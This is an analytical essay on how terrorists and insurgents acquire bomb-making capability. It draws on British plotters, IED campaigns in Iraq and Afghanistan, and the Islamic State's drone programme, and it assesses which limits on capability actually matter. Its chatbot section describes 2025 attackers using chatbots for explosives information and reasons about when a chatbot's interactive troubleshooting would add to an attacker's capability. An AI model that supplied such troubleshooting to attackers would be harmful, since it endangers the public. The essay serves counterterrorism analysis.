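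In the British sample, offenders who had carried out a lethal attack were more likely than other offenders to have learned online, and so were plotters who had attended a training camp. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that the internet is a poor substitute for real training. People with access to teachers also used documents, which fits the view that teachers and documents are complements. In *Same Kind of Different*, a reply to the study, Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017) suggest that some plotters may have gone online to check what somebody had already told them in person.

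They also question how much of this activity counts as learning. A crude search may confuse the person making it, and an enormous download can be as unhelpful as no information. On the other hand, if one member of a cell downloads a document and gives copies to the others, the internet has contributed as much as if each had downloaded it, but only one person leaves a trace. When a behaviour did not appear in press or court records, Gill and colleagues counted it as absent, so the real share of online learners may be higher than 54 percent. But the sample also includes people convicted under Section 58 of possessing documents, and many of them probably found those documents online, which may inflate the figure.

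Among offenders since 2012, the share who had learned online rose to 76 percent, but the number of offenders each year did not rise much. If a shortage of instructions had been holding back many willing attackers, easier access should have increased that number. This is only weak evidence against such a shortage, because policing also changed and the number of offenders doesn't measure how many working bombs were made.

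### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Two attacks in 2025 brought chatbots into this debate. In the first, on 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck's contents exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. The following week the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning, and that this was the first such case he knew of on American soil. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

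On 17 May a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. The FBI said that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. It also alleged that another man, Daniel Park, had sent him materials and spent about two weeks at his home, where they experimented together. Park died in custody that June, so no trial tested the allegations.

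Neither case shows that the chatbot changed the outcome. Livelsberger had years of military training, and if OpenAI's description is right, he could have found the same information through a web search, perhaps more slowly. According to the FBI, Bartkus had a supplier and a partner to practise with as well as a chatbot. Losing the partner might have made more difference than losing the chatbot, but there is not enough public evidence to tell. Stronger evidence would be a case in which an attacker failed with ordinary documents, asked a chatbot about the problem and then succeeded with the same materials and no other help.

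Investigators can also find chatbot use more easily than they can measure its effect. A saved conversation shows that somebody asked, and when, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. We also can't tell from two attacks how many people asked a chatbot for help and gave up, or followed bad advice and failed. The chatbots available in early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so even a clear finding that they made no difference would be weak evidence about current ones.

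Rauf's help to Khan may be a better guide than manuals to what a chatbot could change. Rauf was useful because he could respond to Khan's particular problem, and Stenersen thought jihadists were making too little use of such exchanges. A chatbot can provide them without an experienced bomb-maker. The user would still have to notice what had gone wrong and describe it accurately, which Khan could do partly because he had been trained. Someone with no training might not know what to ask.

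## Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan usually had comrades to learn from, and in many districts they had neighbours who would not report them. They also attacked so often that armies could count thousands of results. This makes it easier to see what changed when skilled people left, makers adopted a new material, or a government banned one.

### Soldiers, munitions and sponsors in Iraq

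The insurgency in Iraq started with more trained men and explosives than most armed groups ever have. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, putting several hundred thousand men out of work. Coalition troops had left many of the army's ammunition depots unguarded, and looters emptied some of them. We know much less about how many former soldiers went on to make bombs, so we can't say how much of the insurgents' early skill came from the old army.

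The insurgents' bombs were effective early on, though. In June 2003, about two months after the fall of Baghdad, insurgents caused more than one coalition casualty for every IED they planted, according to JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008). The troops had little protection at the time, which must explain part of this. By the end of 2008, insurgents had to plant more than nine IEDs for each casualty.

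Shia militias also had help from abroad. American officials said that the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, gave them finished components and training. Iran denied this. With finished components, the militias did not need to know how to make them, but they still had to learn to use them. Because the parts and the training came from the same sponsor, it is hard to say which the militias needed more.

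Most people in a bomb network needed no knowledge of bomb-making. Pellerin reports that Lieutenant General Michael Oates, then the director of JIEDDO, told reporters in 2010 that networks provided money and explosives to people they could persuade to build and plant the bombs. Iraq had about 65 IED incidents a day in 2007, but because cells specialised, one experienced maker could supply many of the people who planted the bombs. Such a network might need a handful of people who understood the work, and perhaps one good teacher for them, whereas the same number of people attacking alone would each need instructions.

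### Incidents and casualties

The official counts for the two wars moved in opposite directions. Most of the incident figures below come from JIEDDO's directors, as reported by Pellerin, Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013), the record of a December 2012 hearing. The figures for American casualties up to 2010 come from *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), an analysis of JIEDDO's data by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Military Periscope's *IEDs Killed 21,000 Iraqi Civilians In 5-Year Period* (2011) reports the Pentagon's figures for Iraqi civilians.

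| Year | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 2,800 incidents a month late in the year | – |
| 2007 | Nearly 24,000 incidents; 7,295 civilians killed | 2,677 incidents |
| 2008 | About 500 incidents a month late in the year | 18 American soldiers wounded in September |
| 2009 | 40 American soldiers killed by early autumn | 8,994 incidents; 179 American soldiers wounded in September |
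| 2010 | Just over 1,100 incidents by mid-October; 8 American soldiers killed by early autumn; 1,327 civilians killed | Nearly 10,500 incidents by mid-October; 388 American soldiers wounded in September |
| 2011 | – | 16,800 incidents |
| 2012 | – | Nearly 14,500 incidents by mid-December; 1,874 American casualties |

The counts don't quite agree. JIEDDO later put the Afghan total for 2009 at 9,300. CSIS warns that officials can present the same raw data in many ways, and that readers who see only the finished metric can't tell how much the choice of presentation affected it. Still, the direction of change is clear enough. IEDs also killed at least 21,000 Iraqi civilians between 2005 and 2010.

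JIEDDO attributes the fall in incidents in Iraq to its own countermeasures, the surge of American troops, stronger Iraqi forces, a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr, and the Sunni fighters who turned against al-Qaeda. None of these removed bomb-makers' manuals or skills. A group can keep both and still stop making bombs because its members have given up fighting or their neighbours have started to inform on them, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of know-how. Much of the know-how probably survived, since the Islamic State was making bombs in Iraq in very large numbers a few years later.

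### How know-how may have reached Afghanistan

Attacks rose in Afghanistan as they fell in Iraq, but there is little public evidence that bomb-makers moved from one war to the other. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, a mathematical study of both wars, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) support the idea with a Wikipedia page about fighters who went to Iraq and two newspaper reports about fighters who went the other way. People surely did make such journeys, but that does not show how many of them could build a bomb, or whether Afghan groups did better after they arrived.

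Afghan insurgents also had their own experience. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017), in *Insurgent Learning*, an economic study of IEDs in Afghanistan, note that the Taliban and their allies drew on nearly four decades of fighting, including sophisticated bomb-making against Soviet forces. Before 2001 the Taliban ran training camps that Pakistani rebels and al-Qaeda fighters attended. In 2008 JIEDDO described Afghan bombs as less sophisticated than Iraqi ones. If Iraqi experts had been teaching in Afghanistan on a large scale for years, that gap should have been closing, though the Taliban may have had less need for complicated devices.

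The evidence for learning from video and documents is weaker still. Iraqi insurgents posted films of their attacks online, which showed that the tactic worked, but viewers can learn little from a film of an explosion about how to cause one. JIEDDO asserted in 2008 that IEDs required limited skills and that terrorists could train over the internet. Trebbi and colleagues partly attribute the worldwide spread of IEDs to online blueprints, but in the same sentence they also mention a large fall in the cost of materials, which could explain the spread equally well. These are general statements, not findings about how a particular Afghan group learned.

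Groups can copy one another without meeting. Insurgents in southern Thailand modelled some of their devices on Iraqi designs, and al-Qaeda modelled its attack on the American warship USS Cole on a well-publicised operation by the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. Al-Qaeda may have needed only the idea, because it already had people who could work out the rest.

Researchers have documented personal teaching better, at least outside Afghanistan. RAND's *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, by Kim Cragin and colleagues, shows how 11 groups in the southern Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza, and southwest Colombia exchanged technology. In announcing the study, RAND (2007) argued that individual experts in conventional explosives matter too, although counterterrorism analysts often concentrate on people with nuclear, chemical or biological skills. Trebbi and colleagues report that the IRA passed detailed knowledge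 of bomb-making to groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories. The groups in the RAND study all exchanged technology, so their cases can explain how teaching works but not how often groups manage without it.

The best Afghan evidence on the role of skilled people comes from the winters. When snow closed the mountain passes, nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan's border regions, and the share of bombs that exploded fell until they returned. Trebbi and colleagues think this is consistent with the absence of the most capable bomb makers and of the specialists who placed the bombs. The part-time fighters who remained could have kept any documents, but a smaller share of bombs still exploded. Winter also changes the ground and how troops patrol, which could explain some of the dip, and some of the missing skill was in placing bombs rather than making them. Still, the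 dip recurred from year to year, as expected if capability depended on having experienced people present.

### A learning curve for fatal attacks

Factory workers usually take less time over each aircraft as they build more of them, and the time tends to fall along a regular curve. Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues asked whether insurgents speed up in the same way. Their work, which appeared in the journal Science in 2011, used a public database of coalition deaths. They counted "fatal days", meaning days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a particular province, and fitted this formula to the gaps between them:

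T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is the length in days of the nth gap, and the exponent b is the rate of escalation. The gaps shrink when b is positive, stay the same when it is zero, and grow when it is negative.

Suppose the first two fatal days in a province are 100 days apart and b is 0.5. The fourth gap is then 100 × 4^(−0.5), or 50 days, the 25th is 20 days, and the 100th is 10 days. Each time n doubles, the gap shrinks by about 29 percent. If b were 1, the attacks would speed up faster, and the fourth gap would be 25 days.

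The values of b for real provinces were scattered around 0.5. Johnson told Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* that insurgents "pretty much seemed to be following a progress curve", the kind that is common in research on manufacturing. Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first gap sped up more. In Afghanistan b was close to 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25, so they could forecast a province's later fatal days from its first two alone. The forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah came fairly close over periods of years, although the real attacks tended to fall behind the predicted schedule. The researchers took this as a sign that the army was getting better at disrupting them. (JIEDDO helped to pay for the study.)

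The relationship between b and the first gap is less surprising than it looks. For any first gap, the formula gives about 24 days for roughly the 13th gap, so a province that starts at 10 days slows to that pace and one that starts at 100 days speeds up to it. If a province's first gap was long by chance, a return to an ordinary pace would look like fast learning. The researchers also estimated b and T(1) from the same fitted line, so an error that raises one tends to raise the other.

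The curve also cannot separate learning from growth. Suppose a single team causes a fatal day every 100 days. Ten such teams would cause one about every 10 days, even if none had improved. The gap would fall as far as in the worked example, through recruitment alone. A cheaper explosive would have a similar effect by letting the same teams attack more often, as would having more foreign soldiers to attack. Oates himself attributed the rise in Afghan incidents to growing troop numbers and increased fighting.

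Johnson and colleagues reply that troop numbers cannot explain the pattern. They listed national events such as troop surges, elections and prison breaks, and found that the dates fitted the curve badly. In Iraq the gaps grew longer after the surge, when there were more soldiers to attack. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but a list of events cannot replace a count of the fighters and materials in each province. The study also left out attacks that killed no soldiers, which are needed to tell whether insurgents were succeeding more often or just trying more often.

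The researchers' own explanation does not require learning either. They call the insurgents the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place, and model their lead over the army as a series of coin tosses, where heads moves the insurgents one step ahead and tails moves them one step back. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. Where the army gets ahead, the province stays quiet and has too few fatal days to appear in the data, as happened in about half the provinces. The researchers note that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents got ahead by luck or by clever tactics.

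### Countermeasures and the value of old instructions

Trebbi and colleagues studied how often bombs worked, using declassified American records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. About 39 percent of the bombs exploded, and troops found the others first, some of them still in storage. Among bombs that insurgents had planted, 46 percent exploded. The success rate did not fall over those nine years, although the United States was spending about $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs and had set aside another $50 billion for armoured vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. Explosions that hit coalition forces were also about as likely to cause casualties at the end of the period as at the beginning.

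The insurgents' success rate can stay flat even when they are learning a great deal. In the researchers' model, their chance of success is their capability divided by the sum of both sides' capabilities. If the insurgents have 40 units and the army has 60, the chance is 40 percent. If both sides double their capability, it is still 40 percent. On this reading, the insurgents improved about as fast as the defences did.

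The rate would also have stayed flat if neither the bombs nor the countermeasures had improved. The researchers acknowledge that the new equipment may have been useless, and there is no full record of which countermeasures the army used, where and when. They favour learning as the explanation because military reports describe insurgents repeatedly changing their devices after new countermeasures appeared. Their data therefore fit Johnson's picture of an arms race, but they do not support the idea that practice alone made each Afghan bomb more likely to work. Incidents increased severalfold while the success rate stayed roughly level, so most of the growth in attacks must have come from more attempts.

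The contest moved quickly. Between 2006 and 2007, the army introduced one countermeasure and the insurgents found an answer to it. JIEDDO said it could deliver new equipment to troops in months, when ordinary Pentagon purchasing took years. American help to Pakistan was much slower. According to *Combating Terrorism* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office audit, the United States bought 110 protective devices for Pakistan's forces in 2009. In April 2012, half were still waiting for customs clearance in Karachi and the rest were in storage in the United States.

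Instructions soon went out of date in Afghanistan, as they did for Ukraine's drones. A two-year-old document might describe a bomb that soldiers had already learned to find. But insurgents could write down what had failed last month, so this does not show that only tacit knowledge matters.

Old instructions remain more useful against people with less protection. In the Afghan records, about 30 percent of the explosions that hit coalition forces injured or killed someone, compared with 55 percent for Afghan forces as a whole and closer to 75 percent for Afghan army units without coalition support. A design that no longer worked well against an American convoy could still kill soldiers in a pickup truck or civilians in a city at peace, where most people have no defences. A fixed document is therefore more useful to a lone attacker in such a city than to an insurgent whose enemy examines every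 bomb it finds.

### The fertiliser ban

Terra Daily's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war made from banned fertiliser* quotes an Afghan official, General Mohammad Shafi Baheer, as saying that until 2007 insurgents made their IEDs from munitions left over from the Soviet occupation. The share made from old munitions then dropped to 38 percent in 2008 and 20 percent in 2009, as insurgents turned to fertiliser. If we apply those percentages to the incident counts, bombs made from munitions fell from about 2,700 in 2007 to about 1,800 in 2009, while bombs made from fertiliser rose from almost none to about 7,200. This calculation is rough, because the official may not have been describing the same bombs that the incident counts cover, but it suggests that fertiliser accounted for all the growth.

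This change fits best with the view that makers need all their inputs at once, though it may look like strong evidence that supply had been holding the insurgents back. Farmers had used the fertiliser before insurgents did, so its presence in the country was not enough. Somebody had to learn how to use it in bombs and then teach others or write it down. After that, the quantity available allowed production to grow.

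President Hamid Karzai banned the fertiliser by decree in 2010, according to GAO, or in December 2009, according to some news reports. Bomb incidents rose from about 9,000 in 2009 to more than 16,000 in 2011, but a surge of American troops also increased the fighting in that period, and nobody knows how many bombs there would have been without the ban. In 2012, fertiliser was still the main explosive material in most of the bombs used against coalition forces.

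The ban never had much chance of working because the bombs needed so little fertiliser. Two factories in Pakistan produced it, and the Pentagon estimated that Afghan bombs used less than a tenth of 1 percent of what the factories could make. Even if a control had stopped 99 percent of a factory's output from leaking, the rest would have been more than the insurgents needed. Pakistan already prohibited exporting the fertiliser, but the border is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small percentage of the trucks at the two main crossings.

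Coalition troops seized much of the fertiliser meant for bombs. Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, Oates's successor at JIEDDO, gave senators figures for 2012 that imply a share well over half. *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops* (2013), an article in The Christian Science Monitor, gives a lower seizure figure, which would put the share at about two-fifths. There were still some 14,500 IED incidents in 2012, and IEDs killed 868 Afghan civilians. If losing that much fertiliser did not sharply reduce bomb production, fertiliser was probably not what limited it.

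The insurgents could also switch materials. GAO reports that experts at a JIEDDO conference agreed this would be easy if the fertiliser became scarce. Barbero testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that another material, which had legal industrial uses in Pakistan, rose in a single year from 13 to 23 percent of the bombs that investigators examined. This may not have been a response to the fertiliser ban. Afghanistan had also banned imports of the second material, and Barbero said that insurgents thought it worked better, so they might have switched anyway. The evidence for substitution would be clearer if it showed the second material replacing fertiliser fastest where fertiliser had run short.

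GAO's main criticism was that the State Department had set targets for stopping smuggling across the border but had no comparable targets for the training, equipment, publicity and legal advice it was giving Pakistan to counter IEDs. As a result, the department could not tell whether much of its programme was working. Pakistan adopted a national strategy against IEDs in June 2011 but had not approved a plan for carrying it out by the following April.

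American officials also pressed the producer, the Fatima Group. Its chairman, Arif Habib, told Hasan (2011), in *Fertiliser or bomb?*, that the company had already stopped supplying dealers in one border province and that the Americans had not asked it to stop production. A year later, Barbero told the Senate hearing that producers in Pakistan had been "less than cooperative". The company changed its position in about February 2013, by Barbero's account in The Washington Times (2013). It halted distribution in both provinces on the Afghan border and withdrew its stock from 228 dealers there. The Christian Science Monitor reported that in May 2013 it was still too early to know the effect. The company also promised a less explosive product. According to AgWeb's *Indiana Governor Pence Folds Posey County Project*, American officials could not confirm that it was making one, and Indiana withdrew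 its support for a fertiliser plant that the company had planned to open there.

Farmers had fewer ways around the ban than insurgents, who needed little fertiliser and could pay a smuggler's price for it. A farmer needs enough for a whole orchard and has to earn the money back at harvest. In *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers* (Safi, 2011), farmers in one district of Kapisa province said their harvests had declined steeply. In Newsday's *Afghanistan bans fertilizer chemical used in bombs*, a salesman in Kandahar said that the legal alternative cost more and that farmers found it less productive.

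### Tracing the parts

Manufactured parts might be easier to control than fertiliser, because fewer companies make them and many carry traceable marks. In 2008 American and allied investigators identified an Iraqi company that al-Qaeda in Iraq was using as a front to obtain electronic components. After several of its members were arrested, coalition forces saw a significant decrease in bombs containing those components, JIEDDO reported. This is the clearest success for supply controls in either war. But JIEDDO was reporting on its own field of work, attacks were falling across Iraq anyway, and it did not say whether al-Qaeda in Iraq had switched to other components.

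Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, did similar tracing on a larger scale with the Islamic State's bombs. Over almost two years, its investigators examined more than 700 components from Iraq and Syria. They traced the parts to 51 companies in 20 countries, including Turkey, Brazil and the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *Islamic State bomb supply chain includes firms in 20 countries*. The resulting 2016 report, commissioned by the European Union, said the group was making IEDs on a "quasi-industrial scale".

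The companies had traded legally, and many of the goods were ordinary, such as mobile phones. NDTV reported that, in the fastest cases, components reached the Islamic State one month after a lawful sale to a business in the region. That leaves customs officers and suppliers very little time to notice anything wrong. Insurgents elsewhere also depend on diverted goods. *Stopping at Source*, by Conflict Armament Research, reports that the organisation has documented materials for IEDs in ten countries since 2020, including Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and Yemen.

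The Islamic State could make large numbers of bombs from these parts partly because it governed territory. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research entered Fallujah in 2016, three days after Iraqi forces recaptured it, and found an IED factory with industrial production and a bureaucracy to run it. A hidden cell could buy the same parts and read the same instructions but could not easily run a factory.

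In June 2016, after two car bombings and an earlier report by Conflict Armament Research, Turkey suspended all national sales of a fertiliser that the Islamic State had been using. The Islamic State was losing cities in the same months, so a later fall in its bomb production would not show that the suspension had worked. Tracing can identify where a group got its parts, but not whether it would have run short without that supplier. Finding that out would require counting the group's bombs before and after the supply stopped, including those made with substitutes.

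## The Islamic State drone programme

The Islamic State's drones are in some ways a better test of what limits armed groups than its roadside bombs are. Most of the aircraft it used for bombing were ready-to-fly consumer drones, so it did not have to learn to build them. Most of the bombing took place within one year, and some of the group's internal paperwork survived. The group also published its results worldwide, which gave every other armed group the same idea at about the same time.

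### From filming to bombing

The Islamic State flew drones for about two years before it killed anyone with one. Almohammad and Speckhard, in *ISIS Drones*, trace the group's drone use to August 2014, when a video showed army bases near the Syrian city of Raqqa from the air. The group also scouted a nearby air base with drones before capturing it. After that it used drones mainly to film its attacks, look for targets and direct other weapons.

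Arming the drones took several attempts. According to Rassler, Kurdish forces say they encountered a drone carrying a bomb in December 2015. International Review's *Islamic State's Armed Drone Program* recounts that in October 2016, two attacks on Kurdish troops failed before another caused the first deaths and wounded two French soldiers. That bomb went off after the Kurds had brought the drone down and taken it back to their base, so the deaths show little about whether the group could yet hit anything from the air.

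By January 2017 the Islamic State was using drones to drop small munitions on Iraqi troops in Mosul. The American-led coalition was then seeing about one Islamic State drone a day. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Islamic State websites claimed more than 37 strikes in northern Iraq between 3 February and the middle of the month, and that Iraqi media corroborated ten of them. On the worst day that the head of US Special Operations Command described, 70 drones flew within 24 hours, up to 12 at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was treating at least ten people a day for drone injuries. Military officials put total deaths at more than a dozen.

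Nobody knows how often the drones missed. *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda* (Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, 2020) collects 524 pictures of drone activity that the group published between October 2016 and the end of 2018. Just over half showed strikes, all of them hits, but some also showed fresh craters nearby, presumably from earlier attempts. The number of attacks is uncertain too. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 257 armed drone attacks by the Islamic State, found in open sources covering 2006 to 2023. If the group carried out 60 to 100 a month from February to June 2017, as Rassler's sources suggest, those five months alone would account for 300 to 500.

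The decline came late in the summer. In June, a fighter near Raqqa told French journalists that drones had bombed his unit three times that morning and that he expected a dozen more attacks by evening. In September, only seven sightings were reported. But in October a drone destroyed a large Syrian army ammunition depot in a stadium in Deir ez-Zor, so at least one crew was evidently still competent after the programme had shrunk. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage consider the depot strike arguably the group's most significant drone attack.

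### The suppliers

Rassler's study is mainly about how the group got its equipment, and it uses two sets of evidence. The first is court and police records on two Bangladeshi brothers who ran technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Rassler concludes that the brothers used these companies to send money and equipment to the Islamic State, and that they bought from at least nine retailers in the United States and Canada between October 2014 and August 2015. The second comes from Conflict Armament Research, which had traced the group's bomb components and also traced nine commercial drones it had found in the field to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. No seller appears in both sets, so the group used at least 16 suppliers in at least seven countries.

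The programme depended heavily on commercial supply, but apparently not on any one supplier. In December 2015 an air strike in Syria killed the younger brother, and within days police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several people linked to the companies. The drone bombing peaked more than a year later. Spanish police say the older brother rebuilt the business from Spain, and they arrested him in September 2017. There were probably other buyers too, since Rassler thinks the known purchases are too few to explain the number of flights.

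The best-documented purchases may not be the ones that made the bombing possible. Investigators believe the brothers placed their early orders for a project to defend against coalition drones, and focused on consumer drones only later. The nine traced drones are also a small sample of a fleet that once had 70 in the air in a day.

The programme was cheap. According to the group's financial records from Mosul, it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon launched a $700 million crash programme to counter such drones, though that money was also meant to protect against other users, such as Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it backs. Given how little the Islamic State spent, a lack of money probably did not stop smaller groups from doing the same.

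### The Mosul documents

Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi military unit, obtained the 21 internal documents from a former Islamic State building near Mosul University. All seem to date from 2015. Eleven are equipment lists or purchase requests and six are receipts or purchase forms, so 17 of the 21 concern procurement. Two others are permissions and two are reports on drone flights, according to the Combating Terrorism Center.

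The flight reports use a standard four-page form. The operator chose one of six types of mission, named the crew and the place, went through checklists for the aircraft and the tools, and recorded whether the mission succeeded. Two of the six types were attacks, so the group was planning to arm its drones about a year before the first deaths. The two completed forms record training flights in different Iraqi provinces, and both name the same brigade, which answered to a central committee for military manufacturing. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked that committee to give the local drone unit "whatever they need from you".

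Most of this paperwork could not have taught a beginner much. An airline checklist keeps a trained pilot from forgetting a step, but it would not enable a passenger to land the plane. The Islamic State's checklists look similar. They would have helped people who already knew the work do it the same way each time, and they gave commanders a record of who was flying, where and with what result. The purchase requests connected people who knew what they needed with people who could buy it.

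The last page of the form is a possible exception because it had space for notes. If a crew wrote down why a flight had failed and somebody passed the note on, this would have turned weak tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, and another crew could have avoided the same mistake without meeting the first one. The files contain no sign that anyone collected the notes or changed the training because of them, but two forms are too few to rule this out. A later version of the form with checks added after a run of failures would be much better evidence.

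The equipment lists also leave out the most important step, the use of the small hovering drones that did most of the bombing in 2017. The only aircraft on the lists are fixed-wing models. Either the group developed its successful method after these documents were written, or it kept the record somewhere else. Books were available too. A photograph published with a summary of *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, 2017) shows an Iraqi officer holding a book from a drone workshop in Mosul, but we can't tell whether the operators had learned anything from it.

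The names in the files suggest that particular people mattered. Two of the fighters were Bangladeshi, although the Combating Terrorism Center had found only three Bangladeshis in more than 4,500 of the group's personnel records. The two may have had useful skills or known others in the unit, but the researchers accept that their presence could be a coincidence.

### Why the programme grew

Cheap consumer drones made the campaign possible, but their availability doesn't explain why the Islamic State managed it when other groups didn't, since anybody could buy the same models. In 2016 the Combating Terrorism Center counted three other armed groups with a sustained drone programme: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Syrian jihadist group Jabhat Fateh al-Sham. Hezbollah and Hamas had help from Iran. Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, which fought in the same war as the Islamic State and had access to consumer drones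 but no Iranian help, produced nothing on the scale of Mosul in those years.

Territory is a stronger explanation. The Islamic State held cities for years, which gave it workshops, stocks of captured munitions and space to fly drones without police interference. It also had enemies within range every day, so its crews got constant practice. A cell in hiding would have had few chances to practise. But Jabhat Fateh al-Sham also held territory in Syria, so territory can't be the whole explanation.

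The evidence on technically trained recruits is suggestive but weak. Almohammad and Speckhard, whose institute had unnamed informants inside Islamic State territory, report that in March 2017 a man with a degree in aerospace engineering ran the drone training centre in Raqqa. They also report that the overall head had an IT degree from a British university and that his deputy had studied software engineering in Aleppo. We have no independent check on these claims, and the informants said they first saw the group's drones in January 2017, more than two years after the first videos. The modified drones were also simple. One industry expert told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have put the equipment together. Engineers may have helped the programme reach a working design sooner, but a group without them could probably have made a few such drones.

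Making and using hundreds of drones took organisation. The same informants described separate bases for modifying the drones, arming them and storing them, with faulty ones going back for repair. The storage base sent drones to the front, and the training centre could send a pilot too. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage also call the programme highly centralised in *The Islamic State Drone Program*. Conflict Armament Research had found that the group's rocket and mortar factories in Mosul worked to common specifications and had their own quality inspectors, and Rassler thinks the drone programme followed the same pattern. This argument rests partly on analogy, because few drone files survive, but it fits the rise in attacks from about one a day or fewer to several a day within weeks. That rise is easier to explain if a system for supplying drones and pilots already existed.

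Central organisation isn't the only way to build a drone programme. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* compared five groups, including the Islamic State, and found that each had followed a different route. In the Islamic State's case, the inputs look like complements. Cheap drones were available to everyone, but the Islamic State stood out because it had the space, people and administration to use so many of them.

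### Why it collapsed

The programme's decline is harder to explain than its rise because several setbacks came within a few months. In April 2017 the manufacturer DJI used its software to block flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July, and Raqqa fell in October. Over the summer, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. More jamming equipment also reached the front.

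Attacks near Raqqa continued at a high rate into June, so DJI's block did not end them quickly, and observers doubted at the time that it would stop a determined user. The older brother's arrest on 22 September came too late to explain the fall, because sightings were already rare by then. Earlier interruptions of supply may have mattered more. Mosul was under siege, and a crew that lost a drone there would have struggled to replace it even if the buyers abroad were still at work.

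If the deaths of specialists had been decisive, the remaining crews should have become less accurate as well as fewer. The record contains sightings and a collection of successful strikes, so it can't show whether accuracy fell. The attack on the stadium in Deir ez-Zor is weak evidence that some skill survived, since it may have been a lucky shot. Loss of territory is the most convincing single cause because it led to many of the others. A group that loses a city loses its workshops and supply routes, and often the people who worked there. It also has fewer front lines where it can use drones, so attacks would have fallen even if every pilot had lived.

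### Who copied it

On 24 January 2017 the Islamic State released a video with nearly a dozen examples of its drones hitting people and vehicles, and many more pictures followed. If other armed groups had lacked only the idea, or what a video can teach, similar attacks should have appeared in many places within a year or two.

Some imitators did appear quickly. Iraqi government forces were among the first and were bombing the Islamic State with small drones by April. In October, Mexican police arrested four men in Guanajuato with a rifle and a commercial drone that carried a bomb. Rassler treats this as a probable copy, though the men had not used the drone and nobody disclosed which gang, if any, they worked for. Other groups took much longer, as Dass describes in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2026).

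| Who | When | What they had besides the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government forces | April 2017 | An army's people and munitions, and months of watching the Islamic State's drones |
| Four men in Guanajuato, Mexico | Arrested October 2017 | A bomb that was ready to use; any backing from a gang is unconfirmed |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat Fateh al-Sham | Over about ten years, to 2024 | Territory and its own unit for research and pilot training |
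| Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula | Mid-2023 | Drones obtained with help from the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen |
| Islamic State's West African branch | From late 2024 | 13 trainers from the Middle East |

The West African case is the most informative. The branch belonged to the same organisation and had access to the same videos as everyone else, yet the leadership sent trainers to the Lake Chad basin in person almost eight years after the first video. Specialists from there later went to the Sahel. This doesn't prove that the branch could not have taught itself, and the trainers may have brought newer techniques than those used in Mosul. But sending 13 specialists between continents is costly and risky, and the group is unlikely to have done it if it thought videos and written instructions were enough.

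Affiliates elsewhere had been flying drones for years without matching the programme in Mosul. Fighters in Libya were filming battles from the air by January 2016, and journalists saw Islamic State-linked groups use commercial drones during the 2017 battle for the Philippine city of Marawi. The reports describe observation and filming, not a bombing campaign. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fights Turkey, did build its own programme, and Dass thinks it was largely influenced by the Islamic State.

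Haugstvedt counted 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to the end of 2023. The Islamic State carried out 23 percent of them and groups with ties to Iran 54 percent, which leaves about 260 for everyone else. Only about 100 of the attacks took place outside the Middle East and North Africa, including 27 in Myanmar, mostly by forces fighting the military government, and 22 in Mexico. The true figures are higher, because Haugstvedt included only attacks with a verifiable date, place and target. Mexican officials, for example, report far more than 22.

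The Iran-linked groups are poor evidence of imitation, even though the Houthis alone carried out 431 of the attacks. Iran sent them people as well as drones, some of which were much larger than anything the Islamic State used in Mosul. The Soufan Center, a research organisation, notes that Iranian military units can train such groups directly and so pass on tacit knowledge. With this support, the Houthis would probably have done much the same if the Islamic State had never released a video.

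### The forecast of 2017

Two weeks after the January video, the private intelligence company Stratfor published *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), a forecast by its analyst Scott Stewart. According to a caption in the forecast, the technique would be "hard to replicate outside the Islamic State's core territory". In the full text, which RANE now publishes, Stewart predicted that a supporter would eventually try a drone attack in the West, but that it would probably kill fewer people than an attack with a gun or a vehicle.

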